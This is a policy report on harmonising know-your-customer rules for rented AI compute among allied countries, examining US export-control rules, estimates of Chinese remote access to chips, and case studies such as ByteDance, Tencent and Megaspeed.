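# Harmonising customer identification rules for cloud AI compute among allied countries

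## Renting AI compute and identifying the customer

Companies that train or run large AI models need a great deal of compute, the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. Most rent at least part of it over the internet from companies that own data centres. Governments can control the export of physical chips at the border. Renting is harder to control, because a customer in one country can run software on chips in a second country that belong to a company from a third. Some governments have therefore proposed or adopted customer identification rules that require compute providers to find out who their customers are and who owns them. These rules differ by country, and many countries have none. Allied governments now have to decide whether to adopt common rules and what those rules should require.

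### How compute is rented

AI chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network connections. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in one place with fast links between them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write in *Governing Through the Cloud* that AI developers often rent because of the upfront cost of such a facility and the savings that come with scale.

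The largest providers of rented AI compute are the big cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and all except Meta rent part of it out. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips and, more importantly for this report, compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

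Smaller specialists, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, compete with the hyperscalers. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis, explains that a customer can rent a few chips on demand at a posted price, but most of the money is in negotiated contracts. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. The leading developers sign for four or five, and rent clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 chips or more at a time.

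The owner of the chips often has no dealings with the company that uses them. SemiAnalysis says hyperscalers commonly sign long contracts with neoclouds and then resell the capacity to AI developers. It has also heard of renters who divide their clusters and sublet the parts. A rule that required owners to identify only their direct customers would miss the final users in these arrangements.

In a mid-sized contract, a company might rent 1,000 Nvidia H100s, an older AI chip still in heavy demand, for one year at $2.50 per chip per hour. The bill for those 8.76 million chip-hours would be $21.9 million, with perhaps a quarter payable in advance. The price is illustrative but realistic. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a range of $2.10 to $2.70 for H100 contracts in April 2026, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*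 (2026) gives the more recent figure of $2.74 for mid-October.

Two units recur in the rules and the research. Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of how powerful a chip is, equals the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, and the 1,000 chips in the example add up to 15.8 million. Researchers more often use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, although most of Google's chips are its own design. Both units measure capacity, so the figures are the same whether a customer keeps the chips for a day or a year.

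The contract above is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer gets raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. Platform as a service adds managed tools, so the customer has less to set up. With software as a service, the customer gets a finished application, such as a chatbot, and never controls the chips. Heim and colleagues use the term "compute provider" for IaaS businesses and for platform services that leave the customer enough freedom to decide what the chips do. They exclude companies that only offer access to ready-made models.

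### What banks do

Customer identification comes from banking, where it is usually called know-your-customer, or KYC. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe the US version, which is based on the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank collects and verifies a new customer's details. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, because a shell company can have genuine registration papers. (The US definition that Egan and Heim cite covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership.) The bank then monitors the account while it is open, scrutinises riskier customers more closely, and reports suspicious activity to the government.

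This took a long time to work even moderately well. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but so did evasion. Customers began to split their cash into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. Money also crosses borders, so the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to promote common standards.

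A compute provider bills by the chip-hour, so it already knows how much each customer uses, which gives it one advantage over a bank of the 1970s. It may not know what the customer is computing, because customers expect confidentiality and some providers sell services designed so that the provider cannot look.

### Why governments want to know

Governments have given three reasons for extending these duties to compute, and they point to quite different customers.

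The oldest purpose of customer identification rules is to trace cyber criminals. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify and record the identity of people who apply for accounts. An attacker may need only one ordinary server, without an AI chip, for a week, so rules meant to trace attackers have to cover nearly every account, however small.

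For export control, providers need to identify a narrower group of customers. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and other countries in its Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. A company from one of those countries can get round the restriction by renting the same chips in a data centre in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, said its November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to stop this (BIS, 2026). For this purpose, a provider needs to know where the customer and its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) have their headquarters.

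The third purpose is to see who trains the most capable models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, initially those that took more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and Egan (2023) calculated in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, that a training run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at the prices of the time. They counted fewer than a dozen developers who worked on that scale. Nationality matters much less for this purpose, and Heim and colleagues recommended that the reporting duty cover domestic developers too.

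The 1,000-chip contract shows how much these groups differ. If the customer had a Chinese parent, the contract would be large enough to bring the data centre under the November 2026 US rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports the rule's threshold as 12 million TPP, which equals about 760 H100s. Yet a year on those 1,000 chips would supply only about an eighth of the computation in Heim and Egan's 60-day example. Two governments that both say they want to "know the customer" could therefore have almost entirely different customers in mind.

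### Identification rules and access rules

Identification rules determine which customers a provider must identify, while access rules determine which ones it may serve. Access rules make some customers "restricted", which means a provider must turn them away or may serve them only under licence.

The two kinds of rule often come together, since a provider can hardly refuse restricted customers without first identifying them. For example, a January 2026 United States rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed certain chip exports to China on several conditions, including that the buyer use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. But a government can also require identification without restricting access, and the duty to verify account holders in the 2021 order did not in itself bar anyone.

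Suppose that a robotics company with a Chinese parent wants to rent the 1,000 H100s. In country A, providers must trace the owners of every large customer and may not serve one with a Chinese parent, so a provider there turns the company down. Country B has the same ban, but its providers only have to see a local registration certificate, so the company sets up a subsidiary in B and rents the chips through it. Using the difference in identification rules this way is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means choosing the country or provider with the weakest rules to avoid stricter ones. If B instead had A's identification rule but no ban, a provider there would know about the Chinese parent and could still lawfully rent the company the chips.

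A common identification standard would fix the first case but not the second. To keep restricted customers away from advanced chips, the countries also have to agree on whom to refuse. Identification may be enough if they only want to trace criminals or see who trains large models.

Leakage is the share of regulated activity that moves outside the group of countries applying a rule. Suppose country A applies its rules alone, and the customers they cover, who used to rent 50,000 H100-equivalents there, now rent 5,000 of those in country B instead. Leakage is then 10%. Some of the customers who left will be restricted ones, and others may just dislike the paperwork. If B adopts the same rules, a move from A to B no longer counts as leakage, and the concern shifts to non-aligned providers, which are in countries outside the common rules or do not depend on the participants' technology.

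### Which countries are allies

"Allied" here means the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. No treaty sets this list. It follows Heim and Egan, who suggested that the United States begin with countries that have major data-centre capacity and named the other seven.

The United States does not treat all potential members alike. In the November 2026 rule, it imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips for Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have sorted countries worldwide into tiers for chip licences. Morrison Foerster recount that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Membership is therefore part of the negotiation, since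 a government whose country the United States treats as a diversion risk may well ask why it should take on an ally's duties.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim published the first full statement of the case for know-your-customer checks on AI compute in October 2023, after Microsoft had called for such checks. They proposed that the US government require them only above a high threshold, roughly the compute used to train the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors from each customer above the threshold, as well as each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would check these against government registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and watch for changes in use. It would also report customers to the government if they matched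 a "high-risk" profile, for instance because of strong links to a country of concern or unclear funding. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

They wanted to require a licence for access by companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions, but opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They argued that a provider can cut off rented compute at any moment but cannot take back a chip once it has been shipped. A ban would also reduce US companies' market share and encourage China to rely on its own technology. The November 2026 rule, which depends on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters, goes much further than they advised.

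Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light, because few customers would cross the threshold and orders of that size go through a sales team anyway. They acknowledged that a customer could split a project among several providers or hide behind a shell company, and that a provider would struggle to verify what the compute was really for. Providers could catch split projects by sharing information with each other, but US antitrust law might prevent this. The high threshold also suits only one of the three purposes. It would catch the developer of a frontier model but miss most cyber criminals, and a Chinese company could rent thousands of chips without reaching it. Two months later, Heim and Egan partly filled that gap by proposing that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute customers in each region were renting.

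Egan and Heim argued for harmonisation because a purely American scheme could, over time, make US providers less attractive and push customers who value privacy towards countries with looser rules. Such a scheme would have global reach at first, because US companies owned most of the world's large data centres. In the December comment, Heim and Egan added that US providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners to escape the rules. They wanted the United States to agree an aligned scheme with its partners, and had already suggested an intergovernmental body for compute modelled on the Financial Action Task Force. Both papers include the threat of withholding chip exports as a fallback.

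This was a forecast, and the paper gave reasons why it might come true slowly. Data-protection law ties some customers to particular places, and a nearby data centre responds faster than a distant one. The only figure the paper gave alongside the warning was Singapore's 15% share of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter, which it called surprising. That figure measures chip sales and does not show that any customer had moved to avoid a rule.

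## Establishing that customers exploit differences between countries

Proving that customers exploit weak identification rules requires finding a customer that a provider in one country refused, or plainly would have refused, and showing that the customer then rented compute in another country because the provider there never learned who it was. A large number of foreign customers in Singapore or Malaysia does not prove this, since providers there may know who their customers are and serve them lawfully.

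The American ban on shipping advanced chips to China, in force since October 2022, left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips, even in American data centres. A Chinese company that rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia in 2025 therefore had no stricter American rule on rental to escape.

The test for each case is whether better identification would have changed the outcome. Nearly all the public evidence concerns Chinese companies and export controls, so it cannot show whether cyber criminals also seek out lax providers.

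### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody publishes the share of American cloud compute that serves companies headquartered in China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, asked the four major American cloud providers for their shares, and none would say. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not seem to have complete information either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas in August 2026.

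The most widely used estimate comes from King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in the newsletter The Substrate. King gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is everything that a Chinese company could conceivably rent, though most of that compute presumably serves other customers. To reach it, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies with no cloud business left 16 million, excluding compute set aside for the leading US AI developers left 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduced this to 9 million.

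The bottom of the range is the amount that journalists have reported Chinese companies renting. King thinks the true number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. I would treat it as a rough minimum, since it excludes deals that reporters didn't find but includes some for chips that the provider has yet to install.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that renting could raise China's compute by at least 60% in 2026. It relies on King's estimate of 670,000 H100-equivalents, so it does not independently confirm that estimate. The percentage also depends heavily on how much compute China has otherwise. A 60% gain implies a base of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million including smuggled chips, in which case renting would add only 37%.

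ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate of rented compute, with a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and adds the values up to show how much the total could vary. The inputs were the possible sizes of clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba use in Southeast Asia, plus ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, drawn from tender documents and other reports. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which is necessarily a guess. ChinaTalk says Chinese use of neoclouds is the part it understands least.

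In a companion article of the same title, ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute from the demand side at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the supply-side total. But the match depends on assuming that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The method also does not separate rented chips from owned ones.

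*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a December report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which estimates that about 13% of the compute China accesses remotely is in data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has roughly 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so this would be about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If that is most of the 13%, China's remote access totals at least 1.15 million H100-equivalents. The report's range for ByteDance is 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so this arithmetic is very rough. Still, about one million H100-equivalents seems a reasonable working figure for rented compute, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

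### Smuggled chips

Some Chinese companies also use chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes rented compute, so it is separate from the figures above, but it is similar in size.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. It then combined the two estimates.

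The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the alleged smuggling, and Nvidia disputes that the Megaspeed chips are missing.

Chip smuggling is a fairly good example of exploiting differences between countries. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, describes Chinese buyers "exploiting gaps in jurisdictional coordination and enforcement regimes", for example by routing chips through Southeast Asia. But stopping them would require identifying the people who buy chips. A rule requiring compute providers to identify the people who rent from them would not stop a smuggler who never rents out compute.

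### ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is the best-documented large renter. It uses Oracle capacity in Johor, Malaysia, and ChinaTalk calls that cluster the biggest variable in its simulation. In an article on the AI Diffusion Rule, SemiAnalysis wrote that ByteDance had "unfettered access" to chips abroad through various cloud companies. Given ByteDance's size as a customer, Oracle almost certainly knew who it was.

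In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on a second Malaysian arrangement, in which ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, on a plan for about 36,000 B200s, or 90,000 H100-equivalents. Aolani had been leasing H100s to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder. Nvidia had no objection to the new plan and called it legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Both Aolani and Nvidia knew that ByteDance was the customer.

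A smaller deal in Norway is more relevant to the design of an identification rule. ByteDance got access to over 2,000 B200s there from Nscale, a British neocloud, but the customer on the contract was a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

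Nscale very likely knew who owned the customer that provided most of its revenue. But an outsider who looked only at the immediate customer would have seen a Singaporean company renting compute in Norway from a British one. A duty to identify the customer's ultimate parent would have put ByteDance's name on record, but it would not have stopped the rental, which needed no licence at the time.

### Tencent and INF Tech

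Tencent, another of China's largest technology companies, arranged to rent AI chips from Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, says Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s. That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents in Japan, which would be a founding member of almost any allied scheme. Carnegie says that such rentals "are not clandestine or illicit".

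Reports of a much larger deal, with Oracle, emerged in October 2026. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) reports that Tencent is renting about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia for five years. Neither company has said which chips they are, so the deal cannot be converted into H100-equivalents with any confidence. The price works out at $1.60 per chip-hour, well below the going rate for an H100, which could reflect a bulk discount or less powerful hardware.

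INF Tech, a smaller Chinese company, reportedly obtained access through an Indonesian operator. ChinaTalk treats the number of chips as confirmed and so gives the case a narrow range in its simulation. It does not discuss what the operator knew about its customer, so I would leave the case unclassified. If the operator knew INF Tech was Chinese, the case belongs with ByteDance and Tencent.

### Megaspeed

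Megaspeed, a Singapore provider with data centres elsewhere in Southeast Asia, is the hardest case to classify. It rented Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspect that it also helped smuggle chips into China, which Megaspeed denies.

Megaspeed had a large rental business. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts from 2024 and 2025 (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Some of the largest were with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. One entry was a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Megaspeed therefore knew its direct customer, and anyone who checked could have found the parent company. However, the records do not identify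 the final users of the compute or show any hardware reaching China.

The dispute over smuggling is about whether Megaspeed's chips can be accounted for. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 and could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it had found there.

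On 8 December 2026 US prosecutors accused a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, of financing server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating the servers' shipment to China. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) calls this the most direct link so far between Megaspeed and alleged diversion. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The company had earlier hired an American law firm to lead a census of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

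Better identification probably would not have helped with the rentals to Alibaba's subsidiary, because Grunewald explains that such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. It might have mattered more for establishing who owned Megaspeed, the provider. Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper, but New York Times reporters who visited its office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. A common standard that only required providers to check their customers would have left Megaspeed's own ownership unchecked.

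The governments investigating Megaspeed also had trouble working together. The United States had been investigating since 2024, and Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. In November 2026 Singapore said it had received only "limited" help from the US despite repeated requests, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). Later that month the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and Apex to the Entity List. Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

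### How much of the known volume involved a hidden customer

The table lists the cases, with chip counts as reported. The counts are not converted to H100-equivalents because the chip model in the largest Tencent deal is unknown.

| Customer | Provider and location | Chips | Did the provider know its customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | No firm count | Yes |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | Yes |
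| ByteDance, through Spring | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 | Almost certainly |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 | Yes |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000 | Yes |
| INF Tech | Indonesian operator | Not included here | Unclear |
| Alibaba's Apex and others | Megaspeed, Southeast Asia | 86,000 found in Nvidia's audit | Direct customer yes, final users unclear |
| Unknown | Megaspeed, location disputed | 50,000 not found in the audit | Possibly smuggled |

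The counted chips total about 289,000. About 153,000 (53%) are in deals where the provider knew the customer and could lawfully serve it. Another 30% are the Megaspeed chips that Nvidia found, where the direct customers were known but the final users may not have been. The remaining 17% are the disputed chips. If those did go to China, someone concealed a hardware export, and if Nvidia's later statement is right, most of them were never missing. None of the 289,000 chips is proven to have been rented by a customer that deceived a compute provider about its identity.

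That result needs some caution, because customers who hide successfully do not appear in a table, while a company like Tencent, which has nothing to hide legally, is much easier to find. There are signs that some smaller renters did conceal themselves. TechRadar's *Banned Chinese firms are simply renting US cloud tech* summarises a Financial Times investigation into blacklisted Chinese companies that reached US chips through intermediaries. Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Better identification might well have stopped some of these cases. I can't add them to the totals without chip counts, but I suspect the amounts were small compared with ByteDance's.

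So differences in identification rules explain little of the known rental volume. They would matter more from now on, because the November 2026 US rule requires a licence for many of the overseas rentals in the table. That gives a Chinese company that wants to keep renting a reason to hide its parent company.

### Whether customers chose countries for their rules

Most of the rentals are outside the United States, although renting inside the country was, and still is, legal. If American and Malaysian rules both allowed the rental, legality does not explain the choice of Malaysia. Rogelberg reports Carnegie's view that Chinese companies most likely prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. If this inference about their motives is right, they are choosing places where the US government sees less, which is close to what Egan and Heim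 feared.

ByteDance also has ordinary business reasons to use compute in Southeast Asia. It makes about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has a large AI team in Singapore, and The Decoder reports that it wants the Aolani chips partly to serve customers around the world. Some of this compute would probably be in Southeast Asia under any rules. But the wish to get round the shipment ban is well documented. TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore who called renting offshore "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who want the best hardware and a structure that complies with US rules.

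How customers respond to a rule change is better evidence than stated motives, and the US has now changed its rules. In early November 2026, Chinese AI companies hurried to rent Nvidia capacity because they expected new US restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). After the restrictions arrived, Reuters (2026) reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving money they had budgeted for Nvidia to Chinese chips. These customers clearly watch access rules and respond within weeks. Yet nobody has shown them moving from a country with strict identification rules to one with lax rules, and a few weeks is too short to see where they will end up.

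Smugglers may be a clearer example. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the Center for Technology and Statecraft report, told Rogelberg that the new licence requirements for chip exports to Southeast Asia will probably push smuggling networks towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe. That shift would be regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense and would partly harm allies, but it is still a prediction.

### Whether the rentals do any harm

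Some people think the United States should welcome these rentals. The money goes to American chip designers and often to American cloud companies, and the chips stay where China cannot seize them. The power to cut off customers, which Egan and Heim stressed, also gives Washington leverage over any Chinese developer that depends on rented chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that remote access was "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole.

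Huang also said that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and critics say much the same. By the time a government cuts off access, the customer may already have trained its model, and it can keep the model. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models offshore. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large training runs, given the delay in sending data over long distances. That objection seems weak because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre.

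Leverage also depends on knowing which customers to cut off and being able to do it. The argument from leverage is fairly convincing for Oracle, an American company that knows its large customers and has to obey US orders, but much less so for a provider like Megaspeed. Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance, secured by a claim on some of their assets, including the business of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If Megaspeed had stopped serving Apex and failed to return the money, Apex might have had a legal claim to the assets that were supposed to be kept from it.

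## What United States rules require

No US rule in force requires compute providers in general to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 but does not appear to have finalised it. In November 2026 the department controlled the chips instead, and companies now need a licence for advanced chips in a foreign data centre that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies. Providers have to investigate their customers to comply, but the purpose of the rule is to restrict access.

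An ally that offers to match "the American rules" could therefore mean two quite different things, and only one of them is law.

### Why renting escaped export controls

US export controls apply to exports, to reexports from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country. In January 2009 BIS advised that a company providing computing capacity over a network does none of these. The provider ships no hardware and hands over no software or technology, so it needs no export licence. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's guide to the new rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that foreigners' remote use of software on American servers was not an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

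The position had limits. In May 2025, for example, BIS warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips for training an AI model if they knew the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China. But an ordinary commercial customer could still rent chips that it was not allowed to buy.

The gap widened in November 2023, when BIS began to require a licence to export advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. (The same test applies to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5, but only Chinese companies are known to rent in volume.) After that, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance needed a licence to import a cluster into Malaysia but could rent the same cluster from Oracle without one.

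Exporters later became unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, had moved it to a different part of the regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement had applied all along. A few days later the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS still had not issued the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule that it had promised a year earlier.

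In the same guidance, BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. It did not define the term, which hardly matters for most operators but matters a good deal for a company like Megaspeed, where the dispute is partly about who really owns the operator.

### The 2024 proposal to identify customers

The 2024 proposal grew out of President Trump's 2021 order on cyber criminals, separately from export control. In September 2021, the Commerce Department first asked for public comments on how to carry out that order, as BIS recounted when it announced the full proposal in January 2024. The proposal was also based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence*.

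BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require every US IaaS provider to verify the identity of its foreign customers and to set out its procedures in a written "customer identification program". The provider would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and the IP addresses used to access the account, and, for companies, the names of the beneficial owners. It would also need a procedure for customers whose identity it could not verify. Providers that bill their customers already have most of this information. Finding the beneficial owners and verifying what customers say about themselves would be the expensive part.

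BIS defined IaaS broadly. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the definition would cover processing, storage, networks and other basic resources on which customers can run software of their choosing. The definition set no minimum size, so a foreign student with one small server would go through the same programme as a developer with 50,000 AI chips. Having no minimum makes sense for tracing attackers, but it is almost the opposite of Egan and Heim's high threshold.

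Accounts belonging to Americans would be exempt from the rule unless someone added a foreign beneficial owner or resold the account to a foreigner. Providers would still have to check all customers to some extent to find out which are foreign, which limits their savings from the exemption and puts at least a light burden on domestic customers.

According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, a US provider would have been allowed to deal only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent identification programme, and would have had to give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. Providers would have had up to a year to comply. A reseller in Germany or Japan would thus have had to follow American identification rules as a condition of its contract, whatever its own government required.

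Yet the proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, as the law firm Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* points out. A customer buying American capacity through an independent German reseller would have to identify itself, but might not if it bought from the American company's own German subsidiary. I can see why BIS wanted to avoid regulating companies incorporated abroad, but large providers could have used this exception to move much of their foreign business outside the rule.

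Providers could also apply for an exemption intended for those that already followed good security practices to deter abuse. BIS asked for comments on what the standard should be. Large providers with big security teams would presumably have found it easiest to qualify.

Two further parts of the proposal went beyond identification:

- **Special measures.** The Secretary of Commerce could prohibit accounts, or attach conditions to them, for particular foreign persons or for whole foreign jurisdictions, on finding that they were a source of malicious cyber activity. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that this would come on top of existing export controls and sanctions. It amounts to a power to make access rules, and an allied government would want to know that nobody would use it against its own customers.
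- **Reports on training runs.** A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Morrison Foerster thought that the definition could take in every sufficiently large model. The Secretary was to set the technical parameters later, so providers could not yet tell which customers they would have to report.

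### What is left of the proposal

Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. The November 2026 rule did not finalise the proposal. It amends only the export regulations, in Parts 732 to 774, whereas the proposal would have gone into Part 7 of the Commerce Department's regulations, which deals with technology supply chains.

The proposal has also lost one of its two legal bases. The 2023 order, on which the reports on training runs depended, has been revoked. The 2021 order, which does not mention AI models, appears to remain in force and supports the core of the proposal: identity checks by US providers, exemptions and special measures. It rests on emergency powers, so the president has to renew the underlying national emergency every year.

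The department's authority over resellers is less clear. The 2023 order specifically told it to make US providers ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers. The department might argue that the 2021 order is broad enough to justify the same duty, since checks on direct customers achieve little if anyone can buy through a reseller. But its legal argument would be weaker than in 2024, and the reseller provisions were the part of the proposal that mattered most to other countries.

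So the department could still finish a narrower version of the rule without new legislation. It has had almost six years to do so since the 2021 order. Export controls take effect much faster because the law exempts them from the usual requirement to consult the public first. BIS filed the November rule on a Monday, and it was in force by that Thursday.

### How the November 2026 rule reaches a rental

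BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it is already in force, though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the text uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. Allies that want changes may therefore need to persuade the Treasury and the National Security Council as well as BIS.

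BIS requires a licence for the chips that the customer will use, but it did not reverse its 2009 opinion and declare that renting out compute is an export. Wiley Rein says this materially narrows the old position without entirely overturning it.

Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 5,000 H100s. The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). It has no such knowledge, so it ships the chips without this licence. A year later, the data centre agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a robotics company with a Chinese parent. US export rules treat a change in the use of a chip abroad as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. The data centre's owner or operator now needs a licence, and Morrison Foerster stress that this applies even if it took no part in the original export.

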